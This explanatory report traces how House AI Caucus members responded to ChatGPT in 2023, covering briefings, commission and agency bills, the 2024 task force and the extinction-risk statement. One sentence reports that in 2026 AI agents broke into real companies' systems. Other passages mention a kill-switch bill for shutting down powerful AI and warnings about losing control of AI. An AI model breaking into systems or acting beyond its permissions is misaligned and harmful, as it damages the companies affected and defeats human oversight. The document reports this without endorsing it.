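# How members of the Congressional AI Caucus responded to ChatGPT and generative AI in 2023

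## What was the AI Caucus, and how did its members try to understand ChatGPT?

The Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus (AI Caucus) is an informal, bipartisan group of members of the US House of Representatives who want Congress to know more about artificial intelligence. It began in 2017 and attracted little notice in its first five years. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes essays, speeches or computer code on request. ChatGPT is a form of generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. ChatGPT's popularity made AI an urgent subject for many lawmakers who had ignored it.

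In 2023, caucus members ran AI briefings and sponsored bills, and some proposed new federal bodies to regulate AI. They disagreed about how much to regulate and which dangers mattered. The proposals came from individual members. The caucus itself had no power to pass laws, and it did not call for a federal AI agency.

### What a caucus can do

The AI Caucus is a voluntary group for members of Congress who share an interest in AI. Congress also uses the word "caucus" for party organisations such as the House Democratic Caucus, to which every Democrat in the chamber belongs. In *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups*, a report for Congress's research service, Eckman (2023) counted 820 voluntary groups across the House and Senate in 2021–22, up from five in 1971–72.

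A House caucus registers by sending the Committee on House Administration a letter with its name, purpose and officers, and it must register again in each new two-year Congress. Registration brings small privileges, such as the use of internal mail. Members may also have their own office staff help with the group's work. But an ordinary caucus has no legal identity or office and cannot employ anyone. Neither the caucus nor its members may accept money, goods or services from outsiders to support it. The caucus cannot write, amend or pass a bill as a body.

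The caucus can hold briefings, invite speakers and bring together members of different committees. One advantage of such groups, according to Eckman, is that they can take up issues where committee jurisdiction is unclear or fragmented. AI is a clear example, because different committees oversee medical devices, banks, cars and weapons. Eckman also notes critics' concern that caucuses may help special interests get undue attention, a complaint that was made again in 2023.

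### How a House bill becomes law

A member introduces a bill by filing it electronically or dropping it into a wooden box on the House floor. The Speaker, who presides over the chamber, refers it to the committees that handle its subject. Most bills stop there. Committees receive far more than they can pursue, and the chair picks which ones get attention, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). A bill the chair favours may get a hearing, where outside witnesses discuss its merits, and then a markup, where committee members vote on amendments and on sending the bill to the full House.

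Leaders of the majority party largely decide what reaches the House floor. They put most bills through a quick procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds vote. Other bills need only a simple majority, and the Rules Committee, effectively an arm of the majority leadership, sets the terms for each one. The Senate must then pass the same text, and a minority of senators can prolong debate because ending it usually takes 60 of the 100 votes. Once both chambers have passed the bill, the president has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto it. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. A bill that has not completed this process when the Congress ends lapses.

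The resolution on AI that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had ChatGPT write in January 2023 was a simple resolution, which is labeled H.Res. instead of the H.R. used for bills. It takes a much shorter path than a bill because only the House votes on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Bills, Resolutions, Nominations, and Treaties* (2025) explains that the House uses simple resolutions to set its own rules, discipline members and state opinions, and that they cannot make law.

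The 118th Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025, had a Republican House and a Democratic Senate. A Democrat in the AI Caucus could introduce any bill in the House, but needed a Republican committee chair to take it up and Republican leaders to schedule it. The House's faster procedure for passing bills required a two-thirds vote, or 290 votes if all 435 members took part. The caucus had only a few dozen members, so it had a practical reason to educate other members before asking for their support.

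### From 2017 to 2023

John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, and Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, launched the Congressional AI Caucus in May 2017. Delaney had set up an earlier version in 2015, according to his office's *Delaney Launches Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus for 115th Congress*. Its stated purpose was to inform policymakers about the technological, economic and social effects of AI, and to ensure that Americans benefited from it "as fully as possible". The caucus still uses almost the same words on its website.

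Nextgov's *Congressional AI Caucus Wants to Separate Fact From Fiction* (2017) noted that the caucus was unusual in starting with no clear legislative agenda. Delaney thought it too early for specific solutions, and complained that colleagues who heard about AI thought of the *Terminator* films. Members "each have their own ideas and concerns", he wrote in an opinion piece for The Hill, and part of the caucus's function was to get them talking to one another.

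IBM hosted the caucus's first briefing in June 2017. David Kenny, the senior vice president who ran IBM's Watson AI division, attended. He had recently written an open letter to Congress opposing a tax on robots and a guaranteed income for every citizen as responses to automation. He wanted job training that stressed skills over degrees. So from its first event, the caucus was learning about AI from a company that sold it and had views on how Congress should treat it.

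Few members attended caucus sessions in the years that followed. According to a June 2023 Washington Post article carried by Gulf News, Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat who took over the caucus in 2018, estimated that a typical session drew 18 or 20 lawmakers. When Dragos Tudorache, a Romanian who co-led the European Parliament's work on AI, contacted the caucus in 2020, there seemed to be little political momentum in Washington.

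The caucus had 32 members by February 2023, according to Goba's Semafor article *The caucus trying to prevent AI-pocalypse* (2023). In May, Goba called it "growing" in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman set to visit Congress* (2023) but gave no new total. These figures do not by themselves prove that interest rose, because membership and attendance are different measures and McNerney's estimate came from memory. Attendance in the spring of 2023 is better evidence of interest.

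The caucus's leaders in 2023 were two co-chairs, Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, and Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, and two vice chairs, Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. All four backed a bill on AI research that July. The headline of Barnabi's (2023) report, *AI Caucus introduces legislation to 'spur groundbreaking scientific research'*, credited the bill to the caucus itself. Eshoo had been a member since 2017, and both co-chairs had been vice chairs since March 2022.

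The vice chairs, Beyer and Obernolte, had the technical training. Beyer, a former car dealer, was 72 and studying for a master's degree in machine learning at George Mason University. Obernolte had studied engineering at the California Institute of Technology, earned a master's in AI at UCLA and started a video game company, the Associated Press reported in 2024. Lieu, who held no office in the caucus, had majored in computer science at Stanford. *Congressman Ted Lieu* (Selvin, 2023) describes him as one of just four members of Congress with a background in the field.

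Their training did not prepare them for ChatGPT. "We've all been stunned," Beyer told Goba, though he guessed he was "a little better informed than the average". In the new Congress, the caucus planned to recruit more members, place aides who knew about AI in their offices, and build courses for everyone else. Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose district is in Silicon Valley, blamed "technological illiteracy" for much of Congress's delay in regulating technology and thought lawmakers should use AI themselves before writing rules for it. Obernolte said he spent a surprising amount of time telling colleagues that the biggest risk was not an army of evil robots.

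In March 2023, Beyer thought Congress should learn about AI before legislating on it, and told Jones and Pereira (2023), in *Lawmakers research AI to help better legislate tech*, that nobody yet knew the upsides or the downsides. Lieu said much the same about a planned bill for a commission on AI, which would wait until members felt "smart enough to know what we're talking about". Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat who had read out a ChatGPT-written speech on the House floor in January, disagreed. He told the same reporters that Congress had let social media companies grow for 15 years without questioning them properly, and that this time it had to get ahead.

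### The briefings of 2023

Lawmakers first heard from the leaders of AI companies. In January, Eshoo hosted Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, for a briefing with lawmakers and their staff, according to Time's *Anna Eshoo*. At an off-the-record Aspen Institute breakfast the same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to members of Congress and previewed GPT-4, the company's next model.

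In the last week of March the caucus held an "AI primer", taught by IBM, again, and Austin Carson, a former congressional aide who ran the nonprofit SeedAI, the caucus's partner in an education project since 2022. According to the invitation, which Axios (2023) obtained, there was "a clear lack of understanding of what AI is", which the primer would remedy in Congress. IBM's head of government affairs, Christopher Padilla, told Axios that consumer products such as ChatGPT carried fundamentally different risks from IBM's own work, and that rules should follow the risk of each use. Medical advice from a chatbot, for example, would get more scrutiny than a restaurant tip. This position is defensible, and many people with no commercial interest in it agree, but it also suited IBM, which sold AI mainly to businesses.

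In late April, Kevin McCarthy, the Republican Speaker, invited all House members to a larger session, which the caucus did not arrange, with Antonio Torralba and Aleksander Madry, two professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). McCarthy had taken members to MIT the year before, and had asked the university to adapt for them a course on AI and quantum computing it taught to generals. The professors explained how AI systems work and some of their problems, including how they can worsen existing biases. Members called it an "AI 101 course". Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, said the session gave "a good description of the complexities of AI processing".

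McCarthy also used the lesson to criticize Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, who had just published an outline for regulating AI. McCarthy told Fox News (2023) that a man with a flip phone should not be talking about such things before Congress had gathered the facts. Both parties could support educating members about AI partly because doing so did not commit anyone to a rule.

The best-known event of the year was a closed dinner for Altman at the Capitol on Monday 15 May, the evening before he testified to a Senate subcommittee. Lieu and Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, hosted it, and about 60 House members from both parties came. That was roughly three times McNerney's typical attendance, though Altman's fame and the meal surely helped. Altman took questions and demonstrated ChatGPT for two and a half hours, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed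 Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). He asked the chatbot to write a bill naming a post office after Lieu, and then a speech for Johnson to introduce it. Lieu found the results convincing, and recalled chuckles and raised eyebrows. *How the CEO behind ChatGPT won over Congress* (Fung, 2023) quotes another person in the room as saying that the members were "riveted".

Those two prompts made the technology concrete for an audience whose offices regularly write bills and speeches. They didn't show how the model produced its text or how often it was wrong, though Altman may have covered both when answering questions. Beyer had already seen similar technology make mistakes. His wife had typed his name into the new version of Microsoft's Bing search engine, which ran on a variant of the technology behind ChatGPT, and got back falsehoods.

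It is unclear whether the dinner was a caucus event. Its hosts, Lieu and Johnson, were vice chairs of the House Democratic Caucus and the Republican Conference, and Goba had announced Altman's visit as House leadership's latest effort to bring members up to speed. But Time credited Eshoo with hosting Altman for a briefing in May, and the Times reported that he briefed the AI Caucus that month. These reports may describe the same evening or two different ones. It is safest to call the event a bipartisan dinner hosted by Lieu and Johnson, at least one of whom was a caucus member. Johnson's role became more important later that year, when he replaced McCarthy as Speaker. Altman met with him again in January 2024.

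Lessons on AI for members of Congress and their staff continued through the summer, and by September the caucus was one of many groups organising them. According to Lee in *What to Know in Washington*, almost 50 researchers, advocates, officials and executives appeared at congressional hearings and briefings between May and early August, and hundreds of meetings took place in private. In August, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2023) ran a three-day boot camp for congressional staff. In September, the leaders of the House Intelligence Committee took members to MIT to ask about AI and national security.

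### Industry as Congress's teacher

Congress pays its staff far less than Silicon Valley does and struggles to keep technologists. Companies were glad to provide the missing expertise. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, argued that spring that nobody outside the industry could understand what was possible, so the industry should set the boundaries itself. Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, called this "a convenient narrative". In her view, it moved accountability from the people the public had entrusted with it to the companies that stood to gain.

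Others objected to the dinner itself. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told Fung that the head of a company facing regulation had been allowed to put on "a magic show" for the regulators. Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament, said of Altman to The New York Times, "He's not only an expert, he's a stakeholder." She worried that the licensing and testing he recommended could favour established companies such as OpenAI.

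The briefings give this criticism a good deal of support. IBM, Anthropic and OpenAI all taught members in the first five months of the year. Companies and universities were also closely linked. In March, Madry told a House panel that government should not "abdicate" its responsibilities and leave AI's future to the big companies. By June he had taken leave from MIT and was working at OpenAI.

West went further and read the friendly tone of Altman's Senate hearing as proof of how well intimate events like the dinner worked. The House dinner is weak evidence for that, because the 60 guests on Monday were House members and the questioners on Tuesday were senators. Senator Mark Warner's dinner for more than a dozen senators came after the hearing. Altman had met some senators privately before the hearing, so the broader claim about access may still be right. It is also unclear whether the lessons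 changed the best-informed members' views. Months before Altman met them in May, Obernolte was already warning against hasty regulation and Lieu was calling for regulation.

Mark Takano, a California Democrat, wanted Congress to have its own experts, so he planned a bill with Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico to fund the Office of Technology Assessment again. The office had been Congress's in-house think tank on science and technology from the 1970s until lawmakers cut its funding during the partisan fights of the 1990s. Takano wanted quick, forward-looking advice that was "not tainted or connected to commercial interests". Congress already got neutral advice from the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office, its auditor. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, thought the auditor's growing resources had already made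 members better prepared for hearings.

Anna Lenhart, who had worked on technology policy for the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, doubted that the gap in expertise mattered so much. Lenhart told the Post that Congress needed to understand the effects on society, the risks and the benefits, but not the "nuts and bolts" of everything it regulated. Lenhart also said members had already introduced bills on data protection and algorithm audits that could deal with most of the problems of generative AI. This argument is persuasive for harms that people can already observe, such as a biased hiring tool or a leak of personal data, but less so when lawmakers have to judge claims about what a company's next model will be able to do. In 2023, members were hearing such claims mainly from the companies themselves.

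## What did Ted Lieu do with ChatGPT, and who wanted a federal AI agency?

Lieu started using ChatGPT publicly four months before he hosted the dinner for Altman. In one week of January 2023, he published a newspaper article calling for a federal agency to regulate AI, then introduced a House resolution on AI that did not propose an agency. ChatGPT wrote the article's first paragraph and the entire resolution.

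### The op-ed, the speech and the resolution

Lieu's *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out* (2023) appeared in The New York Times on 23 January. It opens with a warning that, without proper regulation, autonomous weapons could roam the streets, biased systems could make decisions about people's lives, and hackers could use AI to launch devastating cyberattacks. Lieu then reveals that ChatGPT wrote this paragraph in a few seconds, after he asked it for an "attention grabbing" opening on why AI needed regulation. The result surprised him because it closely matched his views, although he had already told ChatGPT to argue for regulation.

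Lieu wrote the rest himself, and most of his examples were less futuristic. A Tesla had stopped suddenly in a San Francisco tunnel when its "full self-driving" feature apparently malfunctioned, and the crash that followed injured nine people. Facial recognition was less accurate for people with darker skin, so police who relied on it might misidentify innocent people. Madison Square Garden had used the technology to keep out lawyers whose firms were suing its owner.

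Two days later, Auchincloss read his ChatGPT-written speech on the House floor. He had asked for 100 words about his bill to create a joint US-Israeli centre for AI research and refined the prompt several times, according to *ChatGPT goes to Washington* (2023), an Associated Press story that his office republished. His staff believed it was the first AI-written speech in Congress. Auchincloss guessed that none of the dozen or so colleagues present knew a computer had written it. The speech appears in the official record as *Cementing the United States-Israel AI Partnership* (2023), which does not mention ChatGPT. He said he wanted to start a debate. He also wanted a "public counterweight" to the big technology companies, so that universities and smaller developers could use the same computing power, algorithms and data.

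Lieu introduced his resolution, H.Res. 66, on 26 January. He told ChatGPT that it was Congressman Ted Lieu and instructed it to "write a comprehensive congressional resolution generally expressing support for Congress to focus on AI". His office published the prompt and the result in *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The official version differs from ChatGPT's text only in a few punctuation marks.

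That version, which the U.S. House of Representatives printed as *Expressing support for Congress to focus on artificial intelligence* (2023), has four introductory clauses:

- AI could greatly improve people's lives by raising productivity, improving health care and helping to solve pressing problems.
- AI is advancing quickly and could change how people live, work and interact.
- Congress has a responsibility to ensure that AI is safe and ethical and respects Americans' rights and privacy.
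- Congress has a responsibility to spread AI's benefits widely and minimise its risks.

In the one operative sentence that follows, the House supports Congress focusing on AI for the purposes in the last two clauses. The resolution contains no proposal for an agency or a commission and no duty for any company. Readers could learn that an AI wrote it only from Lieu's press release or the news coverage.

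Roll Call's *Lieu, Auchincloss boldly go where AI so far has not* reported that the resolution was 168 words long and indistinguishable from the work of congressional staff. Writing it was an easy test for a chatbot because such resolutions follow a fixed form, and this one makes almost no factual claims that could be false, unlike the answers Beyer's wife got from Bing about him.

The House referred the resolution to its Committee on Science, Space, and Technology the same day. LegiScan's *US HR66* (2023) lists no other action and no sponsor besides Lieu. A simple resolution could not have created an agency even if the House had adopted it.

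### Lieu's case for an agency

Lieu began his argument in the Times with his experience of writing a bill. In September 2022, he and three other Democrats had introduced the Facial Recognition Act, which would have required police to get a warrant before a facial recognition search. It would also have banned such searches at protests, on body cameras, on live video and for immigration enforcement, according to EPIC's *Representative Lieu Introduces Bill to Limit Law Enforcement Face Surveillance* (2022). Lieu and his staff had worked on the bill with outside experts for more than two years, and he expected to need more time to build enough support to pass it.

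That was the work required for a single application of AI, and Lieu concluded that it would be "virtually impossible" for Congress to pass a separate law for each one. An agency could employ experts, act faster, and reverse its own mistaken decisions, whereas Congress has to pass a new law to fix a mistake in an old one.

Lieu thought Congress could create an AI agency despite the difficulty of the subject. He cited the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a precedent, arguing that Congress created it to regulate drugs even though nobody fully understands how a drug's molecules will interact with millions of different people.

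He also thought that a bill to create an AI agency immediately would fail, because there was almost no regulation of AI to build on. He therefore proposed starting with a nonpartisan commission to recommend how to structure the agency, which kinds of AI to regulate and what standards to apply. A self-driving car would need regulation, for example, but a smart toaster might not. Lieu wanted to build on the NIST framework, the government's voluntary guidance on managing AI risks, which was still a draft.

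This is a good argument for using regulators instead of passing a law for every application, but a weaker one for creating a new regulator, because existing agencies also have experts and can correct their mistakes. The comparison with the FDA has a similar problem. Drug companies have to show that a particular product is safe and works for a particular condition. AI is a technique that companies build into cars, hiring software and medical devices, and the FDA already regulates medical devices.

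### The National AI Commission Act

Lieu introduced his commission bill, H.R. 4223, on 20 June 2023 with Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, and Eshoo. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, planned to introduce a matching Senate bill, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and Sen Schatz Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill* (2023). Eshoo mentioned her role as co-chair of the AI Caucus when she endorsed the bill, but she sponsored it as an individual member. Eight more members joined later, bringing the total to ten cosponsors, five from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB4223* (2023).

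The U.S. House of Representatives' *National AI Commission Act* (2023) would have created an independent 20-member commission to study AI regulation for Congress, but would not have regulated AI itself. The Democratic and Republican leaders in each chamber would each have appointed three members. The president would have appointed the other eight, but would have had to take four of them from lists supplied by the opposing party's leaders. Each party would therefore have chosen ten members.

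Every member needed a background in at least one of four areas:

- computer science or AI
- civil society, including civil liberties, ethics and the creative community
- industry and workforce
- government, including national security

No area could supply a majority of the commission's 20 members, but "industry and workforce" could still have supplied ten. Sarah T. Roberts, a UCLA professor who studies AI and supported the bill, told Selvin she feared the commission would be "too beholden to industry".

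The commission would have reviewed how federal agencies divided up AI oversight and whether they had the capacity for it. It would then have recommended any government structures needed to regulate AI, and considered whether one of them could oversee powerful general-purpose systems. Its last main task was to develop binding rules based on risk, with separate categories for unacceptable, high or limited, and minimal risks. The law firm Mintz's *The National AI Commission Act* (2023) noted that the European Union's AI Act took the same approach. Lieu told a forum at Georgetown that the commission would have time to see how well the European law worked before deciding whether to copy any of it.

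The bill set these deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Appoint all members | 45 days after the bill became law |
| Hold the first meeting | 60 days after the bill became law |
| Interim report, with any urgent proposals | 6 months after all the appointments |
| Final report, with a full regulatory framework | 6 months after the interim report |
| Follow-up report | 1 year after the final report |
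| Close the commission | 30 days after the follow-up report |

Even if the bill had become law on the day Lieu introduced it, the final report could have arrived as late as August 2024, leaving Congress about five months to write and pass a law before its term ended. Roberts worried that it was already "so late in the game". Lieu responded to such concerns by saying that Congress could still pass other AI laws while the commission worked, which the bill explicitly allowed.

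The bill would have required federal agencies to give the commission information on request, but it gave the commission no power to force companies to do the same. If the commission couldn't get the documents or testimony it needed, it could only notify congressional committees and investigators.

Lieu thought a commission would be more open than the private meetings where members were learning about AI. In September, at an event recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), he said the public could not know what experts and "Silicon Valley titans" had told him. The commission would disclose whom it had consulted and how it reached its conclusions. Waiting would also show which of the many predicted harms happened.

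In January, Lieu wanted the commission to recommend how to structure a new agency. By June, he was less specific, and the bill covered "any governmental structures that may be needed", which could include existing agencies. He and Buck told the Georgetown forum that they had left this open on purpose.

Groups with different aims could support the bill because its wording was open. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, endorsed it and called a central authority for advanced AI "a critical step". Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, welcomed the prospect of a new agency. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group for technology companies, liked the idea of understanding AI before considering how to regulate it.

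Despite this support, the bill never left the Science Committee. CongressDocket's *National AI Commission Act* (2023) lists its referral there on 20 June 2023 as the last action. Mintz found no indication that House leaders backed the bill, and the day after its introduction, Schumer announced a competing plan to hold a series of forums with experts and use them to develop legislation. Lieu said that this "sounds like a commission to me" and pointed out that Schumer had not introduced a bill.

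### One new agency or stronger existing ones?

At the Brookings event on 14 September, the economist Anton Korinek, who had supported a dedicated AI agency for more than two years, asked Lieu why Congress should create one. Lieu repeated his case for regulators, but said he was "agnostic" between creating a single agency like the FDA and giving perhaps eight existing agencies more power over AI in their own fields. He wanted the commission to advise on that choice.

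Lieu also described a danger that is harder for existing agencies to handle. MIT professor Kevin Esvelt had asked students to find out whether generative AI could help them design a harmful virus. By Lieu's account, they found a way in about an hour. Unlike a car or a drug, a general-purpose chatbot doesn't belong to one field, so it may be unclear which agency should regulate its maker. Lieu thought Congress should consider letting agencies order AI companies to improve their safeguards. He was less convinced that companies needed to register their most advanced systems with the government, because few could afford to build such systems and he thought those companies were already well known.

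Obernolte had objected to a new regulator in April, before Lieu introduced his bill. Elon Musk and other technology figures had just called for a pause in AI development, and Obernolte told Fox News that their warnings were too vague to act on. He said Congress first had to decide which bad outcomes it wanted to prevent. He also criticised a European proposal to make AI developers apply for permits. If Congress did the same before it understood why it was regulating, he argued, it would only be "shifting responsibility from the legislative branch to the executive branch". He saw no reason to expect a bureaucracy to think more clearly about such poorly defined dangers.

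This is a strong objection to creating an agency with no clear purpose, but a weaker one to Lieu's plan, because the commission would have helped define the purpose first. Lieu also doubted that Congress could define AI well enough to regulate it yet. Some harms were already quite specific, including the misidentification of people with darker skin. Obernolte himself gave the example of governments using AI for mass surveillance, and hoped that a data privacy law would help.

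Beyer, Obernolte's fellow vice chair, supported a new agency. In the Washington Examiner's *Leading House Democrat advocates new agency to regulate AI* (August 2023), he said that NIST had the "very best protocol" for using AI. But NIST could not penalise companies that ignored it. Beyer called the voluntary commitments that seven companies had recently made to the White House "the first step towards self-regulation, which I don't trust". Altman also wanted a new agency, while Google argued that existing regulators had the right tools because AI mostly created new versions of old problems, such as scams and bias.

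Beyer's argument shows why voluntary guidance might not be enough, but enforcement wouldn't necessarily require a new agency. Lieu had suggested in June that Congress could make parts of the NIST framework mandatory, and existing regulators could enforce those parts in their own fields. The case for a new agency is strongest for general-purpose systems that no existing regulator clearly covers.

### The House task force

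In February 2024, Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries created a bipartisan House task force on AI and each appointed 12 members. Obernolte was chair and Lieu was co-chair, which gave them the job of working out a common position. Eshoo and Beyer were also members, according to the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024), so three of the four people who had led the AI Caucus in 2023 took part. Johnson and Jeffries asked the task force, which was separate from the caucus, to produce a report with policy proposals.

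The task force met 25 times that year, according to the Ripon Society (2025), and spoke with more than 100 experts, officials and business leaders, according to The Hill. Altman and Anthropic's Clark were among those who gave their views. It published its 253-page report on 17 December 2024. The report contains 66 findings and 89 recommendations, according to CRA's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report*.

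The task force backed sectoral regulation, in which existing regulators oversee AI in their own fields. Obernolte told reporters that the United States should not create "a brand new bureaucracy and a universal licensing requirement" for AI. He thought existing regulators had the necessary knowledge and experience. He later told MeriTalk that an AI model might be far too risky in a pacemaker but harmless in a video game. The task force also wanted Congress to proceed in small steps. Obernolte said in Route Fifty's *House AI Task Force recommends sector-specific regs in final report* (2024) that it would be "foolish" to think Congress knew enough to finish the job with one big bill.

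Sectoral regulation works only if the regulators have enough staff and money. Obernolte said Congress needed to give them more resources. But Axios (2024) reported that Congress was preparing a temporary budget that would keep important technology agencies underfunded into next year.

The report was unanimous, so Lieu and Beyer accepted it, though they had earlier supported a dedicated agency. Lieu (2025) urged Congress to act on its recommendations and to turn the task force into a House select committee, which could hold public hearings, put witnesses under oath and employ its own staff. He said the task force had not discussed general-purpose AI agents, which can carry out tasks for their users, because they "weren't really a thing yet".

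Lieu has since proposed stronger federal powers over AI, but would give them to an existing department. In July 2026, he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In November, Lieu was trying to get the bill passed before the congressional session ended that year.

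## Did Altman's testimony and the extinction warnings change what members said?

The warnings of spring 2023 probably changed how Lieu described the dangers of AI, but he had announced his main proposals before Altman testified, so the testimony can't explain them. Altman's testimony may have helped persuade Beyer that AI needed a dedicated agency. Obernolte's views seem to have stayed the same. A larger change came in 2026, when AI agents broke into real companies' systems and all three men proposed plans to limit catastrophic risks.

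### The three warnings

In March 2023, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and a group of AI experts asked OpenAI and other companies to stop developing more powerful models for six months. They were responding to the release of GPT-4 that month and wanted to give society more time to consider the risks, according to O'Brien (2023), in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*. In their open letter, they warned that AI could take "all the jobs" and lead to "loss of control of our civilization", Fox News reported.

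Altman testified on 16 May before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Only senators questioned him there, but many House members had questioned him at dinner the evening before. Lieu took part in a House hearing the next day, but it was about AI and copyright.

According to a memo by the law firm Akin Gump (2023), Altman proposed safety standards, independent audits, and a new agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability. When a senator asked where to set that threshold, he suggested models that could manipulate people's beliefs or create new biological agents. He wanted the rules to apply to the few companies building the largest models and to exempt smaller ones.

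The other two witnesses disagreed about the agency. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor who had supported the pause letter, wanted a safety review like the FDA's before companies released a system widely. He also warned that large companies might capture the regulator and use it to keep out smaller rivals. Christina Montgomery of IBM thought existing regulators could handle AI in their own fields. Senators from both parties, including Republican Lindsey Graham and Democrat Peter Welch, liked the idea of an agency.

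According to Akin Gump, the senators' chief concerns at the hearing were intellectual property, disinformation, privacy and jobs. Extinction was not the main subject. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, said his "biggest nightmare" was millions of workers losing their jobs.

Two weeks later, on 30 May, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that said reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 people signed it. They included Altman, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Lieu as a signatory.

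The Columbia Journalism Review noted that the signatories did not all agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had left policy proposals out of the statement because a long list "dilutes the message". Lieu's signature therefore shows that he took the risk of extinction seriously, but not how he thought it might happen or what he wanted Congress to do about it.

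### Lieu before and after

Most of the harms that Lieu described in his own words in January had already happened. He mentioned the Tesla crash, biased facial recognition, private surveillance, deepfakes, and social media algorithms that had helped to radicalise terrorists. Autonomous weapons appeared only in the paragraph that ChatGPT wrote. He warned of a "dystopian future" but not of extinction.

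By September, he had a new way of sorting the dangers. At the Brookings Institution, he compared AI to a large ocean and a small lake. The ocean held all the AI that lawmakers could ignore, such as the software in his smart toaster. The lake held three groups that they might need to regulate:

- AI that "can destroy the world", for example by launching nuclear weapons on its own or by helping terrorists make a virus that causes a pandemic
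- AI that can kill individuals, such as the software in self-driving cars
- AI that does widespread harm without killing anyone, such as biased systems for hiring, credit or facial recognition

Most of his January examples belong in the second and third groups. The first was largely new, and he put it at the top.

Korinek, who had also signed the extinction statement, asked Lieu how he explained the risks to his constituents. Lieu answered that the statement identified two risks, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The statement mentions them only to show how seriously the world should take extinction from AI, but Lieu treated them as ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Both of his examples depend on a human decision, either to give AI control of nuclear weapons or to use a chatbot to design a virus. His answer left out the risk, raised in the pause letter, that humans would lose control of AI.

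Lieu's version was easier to turn into law. Congress can forbid the military from letting AI launch a nuclear weapon, or require companies to stop chatbots from helping with bioweapons. A rule against a loss of control that nobody has yet seen is much harder to write. Lieu also asked whether companies such as Meta should be free to publish models whose safeguards users can easily remove, and said he had not made up his mind.

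The setting may explain part of the change. The Brookings event was about the most advanced AI systems, and Hendrycks was on the next panel. In *There's a Lot We Don't Know*, a New Republic interview about his commission bill, Lieu talked about cloned voices and fake videos, and was confident that people could learn to watch out for them. In August he told TIME that the United States should avoid rules that harmed innovation if other countries weren't adopting them, "unless we actually have to". So Lieu had added extinction to his concerns, but it was not the focus of everything he said about AI.

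### Beyer, Obernolte and the co-chairs

Beyer moved closest to Altman's position. In February, he was worried that students would use ChatGPT to cheat. In a Washington Post profile of Obernolte published the week of the hearing, Beyer said he and his staff were still trying to work out what AI legislation might look like. By August, he wanted a dedicated agency. He also thought the world might need a "Geneva Convention on artificial intelligence", but that Congress should settle national policy first.

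The Washington Examiner compared this with Altman's call for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The two ideas are similar, but a convention is a set of rules that governments agree to follow, while the atomic agency also inspects nuclear sites. The timing makes it plausible that Altman influenced Beyer. But Beyer said he wanted an agency because he did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves, so he may have been reluctant to take advice from the head of one.

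Obernolte had rejected the pause letter in April as too vague. He also told Fox News that a pause was unrealistic, since unscrupulous developers would carry on and Congress had little authority to impose one. In the Post's profile of him, published the day after Altman testified, he ranked data privacy, competition and AI's power to influence people's behaviour above the "hypothetical notion of AI ending humanity", in the paper's words. He compared chatbots to parrots, which can produce amazing sentences without understanding them. He still opposed leaving the whole issue to a bureaucracy, and thought agencies should only "fill in the details" of laws that Congress wrote.

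On 23 May, a week after the hearing, Obernolte predicted in The San Bernardino Sun that AI's effect on Southern California "won't look anything like Skynet", the system that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. His office reposted the article under *In the News*. The article appeared a week before the extinction statement, so it can only show that the hearing had not changed his mind. The House task force he chaired in 2024 is better evidence of his views after both events, and he still opposed a new agency then.

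This comparison is harder to make for the caucus's two co-chairs. In February, McCaul told Goba that he wanted to stop all exports of American AI technology to China. That was a worry about a rival country getting AI, and it is little evidence of what he thought about extinction. Eshoo cosponsored Lieu's commission bill three weeks after the extinction statement, but people could support the bill for many reasons.

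### How much did the warnings matter?

Lieu's timeline is the best evidence that Altman's testimony and the extinction statement did not do much to change what members said. He called for a dedicated agency in January, nearly four months before Altman did, and repeated the argument to the Post in February. In April, before signing the statement, he introduced his bill on AI and nuclear weapons, one of the two dangers he later cited to explain why he signed.

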